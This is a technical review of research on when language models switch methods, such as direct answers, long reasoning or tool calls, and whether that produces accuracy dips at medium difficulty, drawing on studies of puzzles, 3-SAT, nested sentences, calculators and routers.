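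The Apple team compared models that write out long reasoning before they answer with closely related models that don't: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The team added the pair QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B in the version published at the NeurIPS conference. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, every model scored close to zero, and accuracy didn't recover as the puzzles got larger.

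The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the point of failure they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. If this counts as a handoff, it is to a worse method, so there is no reason to expect accuracy to recover. A useful handoff, from short answers to long reasoning, couldn't appear in this experiment because the researchers fixed the mode in advance.

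The number of correct moves before the first mistake follows a less regular pattern than accuracy. With 10 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves, but with 12 disks it made a mistake before move 50. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire 1,023-move solution for 10, so a model that followed one procedure should get about equally far in both. The result suggests that adding disks changed what the model did from early on, though it isn't a valley, because Claude failed both puzzles. When the prompt included the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same sizes.

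### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

Critics objected that the models may have run out of tokens. In *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens. Listing the solution once would then take about 2,550 tokens for 8 disks and about 41,000 for 12 disks, which is within the 64,000-token limit. But the prompt told the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution. A model that rewrote the list after every move would need about 81,000 tokens for only 7 disks.

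R1 can't have worked that way, since it solved 18.2% of its 8-disk puzzles, which would have taken over 300,000 tokens each. Shojaee and colleagues also replied that the first mistake came far too early for a lack of space to be the cause. With 8 disks, it typically came around move 40 of 255. But they removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the paper.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection more directly by splitting the Tower of Hanoi into short requests, each asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves from the current position. The model still failed consistently at about 8 disks and above. When two copies took turns, they began to struggle at 4 disks and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

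The critics were right that some of the original River Crossing tests were unsolvable. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has a solution for at most five pairs of actors and agents, and the tests included larger groups. Shojaee and colleagues therefore dropped the cases with six or more pairs. They pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

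When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, their results looked like a valley. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the smallest groups, did worst with four and five pairs, and reliably solved the puzzle with 100. But the boat's capacity also changed, from two people in the easy small puzzles to three in the hard ones and four in the one with 100 pairs.

When the boat holds four, the solver can repeat an easy routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, until everybody is across. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so the routine always works, and it moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and plan carefully. The boat's size therefore causes the dip, much as a fact's position can create a false valley over input length when it changes along with the length. If the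 boat always held three people, the curve would have no right side, because six or more pairs could never get across.

Newer models showed the same collapse. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on easy versions and then dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, at a difficulty level that differed from puzzle to puzzle. These models now have stronger successors, so the exact puzzle sizes at which they failed are out of date.

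### Sudden drops without a change of method

Utsho and colleagues expected a model that follows a real algorithm to get worse gradually, and took an abrupt drop as a sign of brittle heuristics. Their own formula for the chance of success points the other way. If each move is right with probability p and the solution has L moves, the chance of a perfect solution is about pᴸ. Suppose that a model follows the correct Tower of Hanoi procedure and gets 99.9% of its moves right:

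| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which squares the chance of success. Adding seven disks therefore lowers success from 97% to 2%, even though the method and the error rate per move stay the same.

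Utsho and colleagues also summarise each curve by the difficulty at which accuracy changes fastest. This works for a collapse, but a valley has two steep sides, and a single threshold can capture only one.

Some drops are too sharp even for a constant error rate. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *How Focused Are LLMs?*, gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks that repeat one simple operation, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. The models couldn't use tools. If every step had the same independent chance of going wrong, accuracy would decay exponentially with the number of steps n, as e^(−βn). Instead it stayed close to perfect on short strings and then fell much faster than that. The researchers fitted the formula

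accuracy = exp(−β₀ · n · α^(n−1)),

where β₀ is the basic error rate and α is the factor by which the error rate per step grows with each step added to the task. With α = 1, the formula gives ordinary exponential decay. The table uses an invented β₀ of 0.001.

| Steps | α = 1 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 98% |
| 20 | 98% | 88% |
| 30 | 97% | 62% |
| 40 | 96% | 19% |
| 50 | 95% | 0.5% |

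Hou and colleagues suggest that the tokens of a long answer interfere with one another through attention. They show that a statistical physics model with such interference produces the same kind of curve, but they didn't look for the interference inside a language model. Their results are good evidence that the language models don't treat each step separately, but they aren't evidence of a switch between methods. When α is at or above 1, the formula's curve can only fall, so it has no valley.

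The formula also implies that splitting a long task into shorter ones should help. In the example with α = 1.1, a model that split 50 steps into five separate blocks of ten would be right 89% of the time instead of 0.5%, if joining the blocks caused no errors. If the model split only tasks of 50 steps or more, its accuracy would fall to 19% at 40 steps and rise to 89% at 50, forming a valley.

### Changes of method that leave no valley

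When Gemma-2-2b adds an eight-digit number to a second number that grows from one digit to eight, for example, the attention heads that Sun and colleagues found important change twice. Accuracy doesn't recover after either change, apparently because the model has no method that works for long numbers.

Gemma-2-2b also did better when the longer number came first. When one number had a single digit, the model relied on different heads depending on whether that number came first or second. Sun and colleagues call it an "algorithmic phase transition" when the sets of important heads for two kinds of sum differ by more than a chosen amount. This definition doesn't involve accuracy, so accuracy can fall, rise or stay the same across a transition.

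Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, found a change of method that did no harm. They gave models the results of several trials, in which up to 16 variables were each on or off, and asked which two variables determined the outcome. One strategy, which the researchers call permutation, checks each pair against all the trials. The other, elimination, goes through the trials and crosses out the pairs that each one rules out. The number of pairs to check rises from 3 with 3 variables to 120 with 16.

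As the number of variables grew, both the DeepSeek and the Qwen models moved from permutation to elimination. The shift was weaker where elimination is less useful. Suppose 8 of 16 variables are on in a trial, and the outcome is on too. If the rule is that both variables must be on, this one trial cuts the 120 possible pairs to 28. If the rule is that exactly one must be on (XOR), 64 pairs remain. On XOR and its opposite, the Qwen models hardly used elimination.

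DeepSeek R1 stayed almost perfectly accurate with every rule and any number of variables. In the formula for the handoff, h and g were both close to 1, so it hardly mattered which method the model used. V3, which lacks R1's training in long reasoning, got worse on XOR as the number of variables increased. When it had to answer without any reasoning, it failed almost immediately. The exact point of the shift is uncertain, because another language model sorted the answers by strategy and agreed with human labels on only 86% of a sample of 100.

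### Logic problems that are hardest in the middle

In a 3-SAT problem, the solver must decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause gives three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and holds if at least one of them is met. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) uses 3-SAT to test language models because many problems in logic and planning reduce to it.

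Difficulty depends on the number of clauses per variable. When there are few, almost any search soon finds a solution. Contradictions turn up early when there are many, so the solver can quickly rule out whole groups of assignments. Random problems are hardest at about 4.26 clauses per variable, where solutions are rare but the solver must still search deep before it finds a contradiction. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) show this in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* for problems with 75 variables, where a standard solver had to make the most decisions near that ratio.

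A short calculation gives a sense of why. Each clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so a random problem with 75 variables has on average more than 20 million solutions at 3.5 clauses per variable, about 10,000 at 4.26 and only 0.05 at 5.5. Many problems at 4.26 have no solution, but others have a great many, which raises the average. The solutions also lie close together in groups. According to *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026), they break up into exponentially many small clusters as the ratio approaches 4.262, and then the clusters vanish. With a fixed time limit, the solver could easily show a performance valley around this ratio while using the same method throughout.

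Language models mostly don't show this valley. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 of them on 320 problems at each of five clause-to-variable ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost every time. That answer is nearly always right at 3.5 and nearly always wrong from 5.0 up, so their accuracy fell from around 100% towards zero as the ratio rose. GPT-5 and o1 did much better at high ratios.

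A slightly cleverer shortcut would produce a valley without any search. A model could count the clauses and answer "satisfiable" when there are fewer than 4.26 per variable and "unsatisfiable" when there are more. It would almost always be right away from the boundary, on either side, and right about half the time near it. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) reports the same kind of narrow uncertain band for problems written as English sentences, so the shortcut could work there too. A valley at the boundary is therefore weak evidence that a model searches the way a solver does.

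To rule out such shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of problems that differ by one small edit, such as a deleted clause, and only one problem in each pair has a solution. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both problems correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gives 50% accuracy but solves none of the pairs, and counting clauses does hardly any better. Models without long reasoning typically solved fewer than 20% of the pairs with 25 variables. GPT-5 solved 79% of those pairs but only 35% of the pairs with 50 variables, where most of its runs timed out.

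*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) instead kept the number of clauses per variable almost constant and varied how hard the problems were for solvers. In the main problems, each link in a network is on or off, and a rule for each point sets whether the number of its links that are on must be odd or even. Every link touches two points, so the points' totals must add up to an even number. Verma chose rules that require an odd sum, so every problem is unsatisfiable. A solver finds this out quickly when the network is a ladder, but runs into roughly 50 times as many dead ends when it is a random network with about 60 variables.

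The table gives accuracy in per cent, with two kinds of random problem for comparison.

| Problem | Correct answer | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder (easy for solvers) | Unsatisfiable | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Tangle (hard for solvers) | Unsatisfiable | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Random, about 6 clauses per variable | Unsatisfiable | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Random, about 3 clauses per variable | Satisfiable | 92 | 100 | 38 |

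Llama 3.3 and Mistral did better on the ladders than on the tangles, but Llama 4 did much better on the tangles, and the difference across all three models was only 1.7 points. The unsatisfiable random problems were the easiest for the solver and among the hardest for every model. Llama 4 apparently answered "satisfiable" to every random problem, whatever the ratio.

The way a problem was written could matter more than its logic. Pigeonhole problems ask whether each pigeon can have its own hole when there is one hole too few. Llama 3.3 correctly judged all five of these problems impossible, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 7% after Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which leaves the logic unchanged.

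These three models weren't built for long reasoning, and Verma had to leave a fourth, gpt-oss-120b, out of the main results because it gave no usable answer to 78% of the problems. A stronger reasoning model might still have the most trouble where solvers do. But the study does show that testers can't assume the same range of problems is hard for both models and solvers. Even for solvers, difficulty depends on the method, since the argument about odd and even totals settles every tangle in a few lines.

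### Nested sentences

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, used sentences with clauses inside clauses. A level 1 sentence is "The cat that the dog chased meowed." At level 2, it becomes "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed", and the nesting continues up to level 6. The questions cover who did what, how many people or things there are, and what led to what.

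Without long reasoning, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell steadily, from about 80% at level 1 to between 24% and 52% at level 6. The models may have changed methods as the level rose. At the first two levels, they did about equally well on sensible sentences and on absurd ones in which, for example, a mailman seats a waiter. From level 3 they did better on the sensible ones, and the gap grew. The researchers conclude that the models relied less on grammar and more on what usually happens in the world. This would be a switch from a general method to a heuristic, the opposite of the calculator example, and nothing would then bring accuracy back up.

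People's accuracy on the sensible sentences fell from 83% at level 1 to 67% at level 2 and 39% at level 3, then rose to 72% at level 4. But each level used only one sentence, and a different group of three people answered six questions about it, so the percentages represent 15, 12, 7 and 13 correct answers out of 18. The dip at level 3 could have occurred because the sentence was awkward or the readers were tired.

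Claude's results with its thinking mode on contain a better-supported dip, on the questions of medium difficulty. Half of these ask how many people or things the sentence mentions, and the other half ask, for example, what the one that was chased did. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Sentences | Thinking | Level 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Off | 95.7 | 74.4 | 60.3 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 55.7 |
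| Sensible | On | 94.2 | 75.0 | 84.2 | 93.0 | 92.2 | 84.1 |
| Absurd | Off | 95.0 | 76.1 | 61.8 | 59.9 | 55.6 | 57.4 |
| Absurd | On | 82.5 | 66.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 71.0 |

With thinking on, accuracy on both sets of sentences drops by 16 to 19 points at level 2 and then recovers. Each level-2 figure is based on 180 questions, but these are not fully independent because the counting question recurs three times for every sentence. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain two dips of this size at the same level.

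The counting questions may be responsible. In some of the reasoning the researchers examined, Claude counted correctly at first, then changed to a wrong number after going over the sentence again. That doesn't explain why level 2 suffered most. Thinking made almost no difference to the sensible sentences at level 2 but added 29 points at level 4, possibly because Claude reasoned only briefly about sentences that looked easy. The researchers didn't report how long it reasoned at each level, so their results can't confirm this.

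## Deciding when to use a tool or to reason at length

Most changes of method happen inside a model, where researchers can only infer them. But when a model can call a calculator or write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, the transcript shows whether it did. Testers can also choose the method for it. Published results include clear switches between these methods, some with almost no loss of accuracy. So far, the evidence for a performance valley around such a switch is only indirect.

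### Running every question three ways

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, ran the same questions without a tool, with the tool required, and with the model free to choose. This *forced-method test* measures every part of the formula for A(x). The run without a tool gives the heuristic's accuracy h, the run with the tool required gives the general method's accuracy g, and the free run gives both A and the share s of questions on which the model uses the tool.

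With a late handoff, the model would often skip the tool over some middle range of difficulty and score far lower than it does on the same questions when required to use it. On harder questions, it would nearly always use the tool, and its score would recover. A researcher needs all three results at each level of difficulty to see this pattern, because an average over all the questions mixes the middle range with easier and harder questions.

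The team tested six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In one task, the model writes a paragraph about each of 500 people, places, products and other named things from real chats, with web search as the tool. The score is the average share of correct claims in a paragraph. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it chose for itself and searched for 32% of the names. Picking the better of the no-search and always-search paragraphs for each name would have scored 0.94, but this is possible only in hindsight.

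That nine-point gap overstates how badly GPT-5.5 chooses. Its answers vary from run to run, so the better of two attempts scores higher on average than a single attempt, even if the tool makes no difference. For example, when answers are scored only as right or wrong and each attempt has an independent 85% chance of being right, at least one of two attempts is right about 98% of the time.

Some of the gap is real, though, because searching can make answers worse. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, described "Sky Blue" from memory, it wrote about the colour and got every claim right. With search results about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, it wrote about football and scored 0.58. Forcing a search lowered the model's score on 32% of the 150 names it already described almost perfectly, and raised it on 44% of the other 350.

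### A calculator for long numbers

These names can't show a valley because, unlike numbers, they have no order of difficulty. One of the calculator tasks in Wu and colleagues' appendix is close to the multiplication example. The task is to square 1,000 numbers with 4 to 40 digits, 22 on average. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model | No calculator | Calculator imposed | Free choice | Calculator use under free choice |
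|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0 | 66 | 35 | 56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The researchers recorded the length of each number but reported accuracy and calculator use only for the whole set. The averages still show that five of the seven models used the calculator on practically every number, so they had no real switch to it anywhere between 4 and 40 digits. GPT-5.5 made at most about five errors in 1,000.

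GPT-OSS-120B did switch. It answered roughly 30 of the 1,000 problems directly and made about 10 errors across the whole set. If all the errors were direct answers, it failed on about a third of the numbers it squared directly. Those numbers might be the shortest in the set. If so, there could be a small valley near the lower end, which accuracy by digit count would reveal.

Mistral's choices about when to use the calculator were no better than chance. The calculator would have given it the right answer on 656 problems, but Mistral skipped it on 305 of those. The calculator would have worked on 69% of the problems where Mistral skipped it and 63% of those where Mistral used it. Choosing badly hurt its accuracy, but nothing suggests that it chose worse at medium lengths.

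Two problems affect the unaided scores. GPT-5.5 reportedly gets 19% of squares wrong by itself, so the best choice in hindsight would use the calculator on only those 19%. The paper instead lists the best choice as using the calculator 100% of the time, so one of the two figures must be wrong. The team also capped answers at 512 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a long multiplication step by step.

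In a second task, with products such as 635 × 270 × 229 × 850 × 13, models successfully switched from their own arithmetic to a calculator. GPT-OSS-120B got 90% right without the calculator. When free to choose, it used the calculator on 61% of the products and got nearly all of them right. Had it picked that 61% at random, about 4% of its answers would have been wrong. It evidently switched well before its own arithmetic became unreliable, and so made about 500 unnecessary calls. GPT-5.5 behaved similarly. It used the calculator on 66% of the products when it had the choice, and got 99% right when it had no calculator.

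A calculator works as a general method only if the model can operate it. On GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with large numbers instead of the usual small ones, requiring models to use a calculator lowered the accuracy of all six open models. GPT-OSS-120B fell only from 66% to 64%, but Llama 3.2 3B fell from 18% to 2%. A model must first turn the story into the right calculation, and Llama apparently couldn't use the calculator's output even when it was given the calculation, since it scored zero on the squares. Switching such a model to the tool earlier would lower its accuracy.

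### Easy, medium and hard tasks

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, present When2Tool, a benchmark of 18 environments, each with its own tools and with tasks designed to be easy, medium or hard. Some environments test calculation, from 20 + 20 to products of numbers in the billions and trillions. Others test knowledge, from the capital of France to facts about invented places that no model can know. The rest test whether a model can follow a procedure, such as tracing what code will print. In three environments, the model has to chain three steps together.

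The team tested six models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Without tools, their average accuracy was 69.4% on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, with no dip in the middle, as one would expect when the models have no second method.

When given tools and no special instructions, the models called the tools too often. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. The extra calls waste money, but they also protect against a valley. A model that calls a tool for almost everything switches from direct answers to tools on the easiest tasks, where a direct answer would usually have been right too.

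For runs with tools, Sun and colleagues report overall accuracy for every model but chart accuracy by level only for the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B. We therefore can't tell from their published numbers whether accuracy dips at the medium level. They also report how much accuracy each level loses when the prompt changes, and those losses include the closest thing to a late handoff in any of this work.

### What happens when a prompt discourages calls

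One of the prompts describes tools as expensive and instructs the model to use them sparingly. On average over the six models, this lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on easy tasks, 7.9 on medium ones and 11.1 on hard ones. Accuracy also fell the most per call saved on hard tasks. For Qwen3-4B, it fell by 17 points for each call saved per task on easy tasks, 24 on medium ones and 42 on hard ones. A late handoff from reasoning to tools should lower accuracy most on medium tasks, but on average this prompt lowered it most on hard ones.

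The pattern changes for some models when the prompt also asks them to reason, before they act, about whether they need a tool. The table shows how many points of accuracy the four Qwen models lost compared with the default prompt, with the number of calls saved per task in brackets.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.7 (0.83) | 17.9 (0.62) | 18.4 (0.61) |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5 (0.86) | 22.4 (0.90) | 13.0 (0.35) |
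| Qwen3-14B | 4.4 (0.67) | 10.4 (0.62) | 9.7 (0.28) |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.6 (0.80) | 8.8 (0.56) | 5.3 (0.21) |

The three larger models lost the most on medium tasks. They still called tools for most of the hard tasks but skipped many more calls on the medium ones, where a direct answer is often wrong. We would expect this pattern if the models switch from direct answers to tools too late as tasks get harder.

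Whether the result is a valley depends on the models' accuracy at each level with the default prompt. Qwen3-4B's accuracy with that prompt was 89.2% over all levels. If it was the same at each level, the new prompt lowered it to 74.7% on easy tasks, 66.8% on medium ones and 76.2% on hard ones, a valley of about eight points. If it was at least 9.4 points higher on medium tasks than on hard ones, there was no valley. For Qwen3-14B, a difference of only 0.7 points would be enough to remove the valley. The accuracies at each level would settle the question, and the team must have them, since it calculated the losses from them.

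The general method failed for the Llama models. When asked to reason first, they described the tool calls they meant to make but almost never made a valid one. When the sparing prompt was added, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell by 4.8 points on easy tasks, 18.9 on medium ones and 63.3 on hard ones. Without a working general method, its accuracy could not recover on the hard tasks.

These results suggest that pressure to save money is a likely cause of valleys. By default, the models used tools so freely that they could hardly hand off too late. Telling them to use tools less moved the handoff towards harder tasks. A developer who then checked only very easy and very hard requests would miss some of the resulting failures.

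### Can a model tell when it needs help?

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the models have the information to choose well. They recorded each model's internal activity after it had processed the task but before it wrote anything. They then used a linear probe, a weighted sum of the recorded values, to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. They fitted the weights on 900 tasks and tested them on 2,250 others.

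They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that the model fails without tools than to a randomly chosen task that it solves without them. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The six models' probes reached 0.89 to 0.96.

Part of that success comes from comparing hard tasks with easy ones, which is the simplest case. For every model, AUROC was lowest of the three difficulty levels among medium tasks, at between 0.83 and 0.91. That is still far better than chance, but medium tasks are where the signal would be most useful.

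A method called Probe&Prefill also uses the probe to choose whether the model calls a tool. It starts the model's reply with a sentence saying either that the model can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool. Averaged over the six models, this reduced tool use by about half a tool call per task and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. The loss was 1.1 points on easy tasks, 3.4 on medium ones and 0.8 on hard ones. Better choices therefore avoided most of the accuracy loss on hard tasks but left a small loss on medium ones, where the need for a tool is hardest to predict.

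Counting a model's tool calls is a more reliable way to find where it switches to a tool than asking it whether it needs help. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 rarely reported needing help with GSM-Hard problems, yet sometimes used the calculator on problems for which it had reported no need.

### Choosing whether to reason at length

Long reasoning can play the same role as a tool, since it takes more computation than a direct answer and helps mainly on hard problems. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answer 500 problems both with reasoning and directly. To get direct answers, they began the model's reply with an empty reasoning section. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, and the model answered each one 16 times with each method. Direct answers were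 about as accurate as reasoned ones on levels 1 to 3, and slightly more accurate on level 1. Reasoning clearly improved accuracy only on harder problems.

The team then trained the model to choose. A right answer earned a reward of 1, and skipping the reasoning earned a small bonus, δ. On a problem where direct answers are right with probability h and reasoned ones with probability g, the average reward is h + δ for answering directly and g for reasoning. Answering directly therefore pays whenever

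g − h < δ.

This limits how late the handoff can be. A model that learned the rule perfectly would never lose more than δ in accuracy on any problem. With δ = 0.05, the value the team mostly used, it could lose at most five percentage points at any level of difficulty.

The table compares the trained 7B model with the original on three sets of increasing difficulty: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 (the 500 competition problems) and AIME 2024 (30 olympiad-level problems). The figures are in per cent.

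| Problems | Original, always reasons | Original, never reasons | Trained, free choice | Direct answers under free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 85.1 | 91.0 | 99.6 |
| MATH500 | 90.2 | 80.6 | 92.0 | 76.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.5 | 24.2 | 55.6 | 6.3 |

The last column clearly shows the handoff, which did no visible harm. The trained model, choosing freely, did better than the original model did with either method imposed, on all three sets and on most of the five MATH levels. This is not a full forced-method test, however, because training may have improved the answers as well as the choice, which could hide a loss from choosing badly.

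Zhang and colleagues also varied the bonus, δ, for a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. A larger bonus in effect delays the handoff. As δ increased from 0 to 0.1, the share of direct answers on AIME rose from 0.2% to 83.5%, and accuracy fell from 34.8% to 26.7%. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 78.2% on MATH500, but only from 84.6% to 82.5% on GSM8K. All three losses are below the predicted limit of ten points.

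These numbers don't form a valley either, because accuracy doesn't recover on the hardest problems. Long reasoning works on harder problems than direct answers do, but it also fails on many AIME problems, so accuracy is lowest there regardless of where the model switches between the two. Accuracy is also lowest on the largest puzzles, where reasoning models collapse. Tools are a better place to look for a valley than reasoning, because a calculator works just as well on forty digits as on ten.

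### Models that reason when told not to

A model can also start reasoning at length when prompted to skip it. In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) began three models' replies with a short note, written as if by the model, saying that it had finished thinking. The models often reasoned anyway, and more often on harder problems. Qwen3-32B reasoned on 2% of the GSM8K problems, 17% of MATH500 and 60% of AIME 2024. For QwQ-32B, the shares were 26%, 76% and 93%.

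The models sometimes complied and answered directly when they should have reasoned. QwQ-32B, for example, answered that a mixture contained 16 litres of water instead of 15. One would expect near misses like this just before a model switches from the shortcut to reasoning, where the shortcut still gets close. The evidence on accuracy is limited, though. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered only four AIME problems directly and got one right, compared with three when it reasoned normally.

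Reasoning that starts in the wrong place can be less accurate than normal reasoning. Qwen3-32B was as accurate as usual, at 93%, on the 30 GSM8K problems where it ignored the note, but the 14B model did clearly worse than usual when it ignored the note. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the 14B model learned by imitating complete chains of reasoning, and that the note put it in a situation it hadn't met in training. This resembles interference between two methods. If the loss of accuracy occurred mainly on problems of medium difficulty, it could produce a valley even in a model that correctly recognised when to reason.

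### Routers that pick a model

A router is a program that decides which model should handle a request, usually to save money by sending easy requests to a small model. The formula for A(x) also applies to routers, with h as the small model's accuracy, g as the large model's accuracy and s as the share of requests that go to the large model.

Suppose the small model gets 98% of easy requests, 70% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones right, and the large model gets 99%, 97% and 90%. If the router sends the large model 5% of easy requests, 30% of medium ones and 95% of hard ones, overall accuracy is 98% on easy requests, 78% on medium ones and 86% on hard ones. This valley at medium difficulty would not appear if the large model handled every request.

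A router that receives only the text of a request has to predict what each model can do with it. Wu and colleagues tested a related case, in which a small separate model decided from the question alone whether GPT-OSS-120B should search the web. On the 500 names, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.71 with 348 searches under this method and 0.72 with 152 searches when it decided for itself. It scored 0.78 with 351 searches when a predictor based on its internal activity decided. The two predictors called for about the same number of searches, so the difference in score comes from which questions they selected.

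Companies that operate routers can run a forced-method test without access to a model's internals by sending the same requests to the small model, the large model and the router, then comparing the three scores at each level of difficulty. Outside testers can do this only if they can reach both models separately and find out which one answered each request sent through the router.

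## Telling a handoff valley from other dips

A change of method can cause a dip on an accuracy curve, but so can too few questions, an uneven mix of questions, or the scoring. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) did more than most to rule out these other explanations. They tested copies of the open model OLMo3-32B saved at different points in training. In one test, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model answers 8 if it does the sum and 4 if it continues the pattern. OLMo3-32B's accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

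Scores on ten ordinary datasets stayed steady over the same training, so the saved copies weren't simply erratic. The swings remained when the team measured how much more probable the right answer was than the wrong one. A single extra training step barely changed the results, and averaging the weights of five saved copies reduced the swings but didn't remove them. The evidence for a change of method still comes from the model's answers. A copy that followed the pattern on one dataset also often did well on another dataset in the same kind of test, so the model hadn't simply changed its method on every dataset at once.

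### The cases compared

The table sorts the main cases by their most likely cause.

| Cause | Variable and case | Methods | Shape | Evidence of a change of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late handoff | Difficulty: Qwen3 models told to save tool calls | Direct answer, tool | Biggest loss on medium tasks; valley possible | Direct: transcripts show the calls |
| Wrong method | Model size: NeQA, Hindsight Neglect | Distractor task, real task | Valley | Indirect: wrong answers fit the distractor |
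| Wrong method | Examples: GPT-4 on sums plus one | Addition, new rule | Consistency dips at four examples | Fairly direct: most answers fit one rule |
| Wrong method | Examples: small transformers | Retrieving a task, learning one | Error rises, then falls | Fairly direct: known algorithms match the outputs |
| Wrong method | Training: OLMo3-32B | Counting pattern, arithmetic | Repeated sharp drops | Indirect: answers fit the pattern |
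| Interference | Text length: Phi-3 past 4,096 tokens | Short and long position factors | Failing band, by users' reports | Direct: the switch is in the code |
| Handoff without a valley | Difficulty: model trained to choose when to reason | Direct answer, long reasoning | Decline | Direct: transcripts show the reasoning |
| Plain decline | Digits: Gemma-2-2b addition | Two groups of attention heads | Decline | Fairly direct: activation patching |
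| Plain decline | Prompt length: padded questions | One | Decline | None |
| Plain decline | Puzzle size: Tower of Hanoi | Fixed by the testers | Collapse | None |
| Training gap | Digits: multiplication at 5 and 35 | None for lengths between | Success only at trained lengths | None |
| Hard band | Clauses per variable: 3-SAT solver | One search method | Most work near 4.26 | None |
| Position preference | Position: fact in mid-prompt | No switch needed | Valley | None |
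| Unknown | Prompt length: Qwen3-8B at 4,096 tokens | Unknown | Dip | None |

For the best-measured valleys, there is only indirect evidence that the model changed methods. Where transcripts or code clearly show the change, nobody has published accuracy figures that confirm a valley.

### Could it be chance?

A harness is the instructions and software around a model working as an agent. Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, tested six models on 24 small file-handling tasks with three harnesses. The light harness contained little more than the task. The balanced one added a four-step process and a list of allowed files, and the strict one had six stages and explicit criteria for success. Qwen3.5-122B, with long reasoning on, passed 87.5% of the tasks with the light harness, 75.0% with the balanced one and 91.7% with the strict one. Cho suggests partial instructions may have given the model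 conflicting signals.

Qwen attempted each task once per harness, so the percentages stand for 21, 18 and 22 passes out of 24. If the harness made no difference and Qwen's 11 failures fell at random among its 72 runs, the balanced harness would get six or more of them about 10% of the time. Since Cho tested six models, at least one result like this would turn up about half the time. Each side of the dip is even weaker evidence on its own. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between balanced and light 46% of the time, and as large as the one between balanced and strict 24% of the time. The dip could easily be noise, and Cho calls the results preliminary.

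The individual failures give some reason to investigate further. Eight of the tasks require an answer in JSON, a strict data format. Qwen passed all eight with both the light and strict harnesses but failed five with the balanced one. Across all tasks, Qwen failed six times with the balanced harness, each time because of a formatting error. Picking out the eight JSON tasks after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is, so a fair test needs new JSON tasks.

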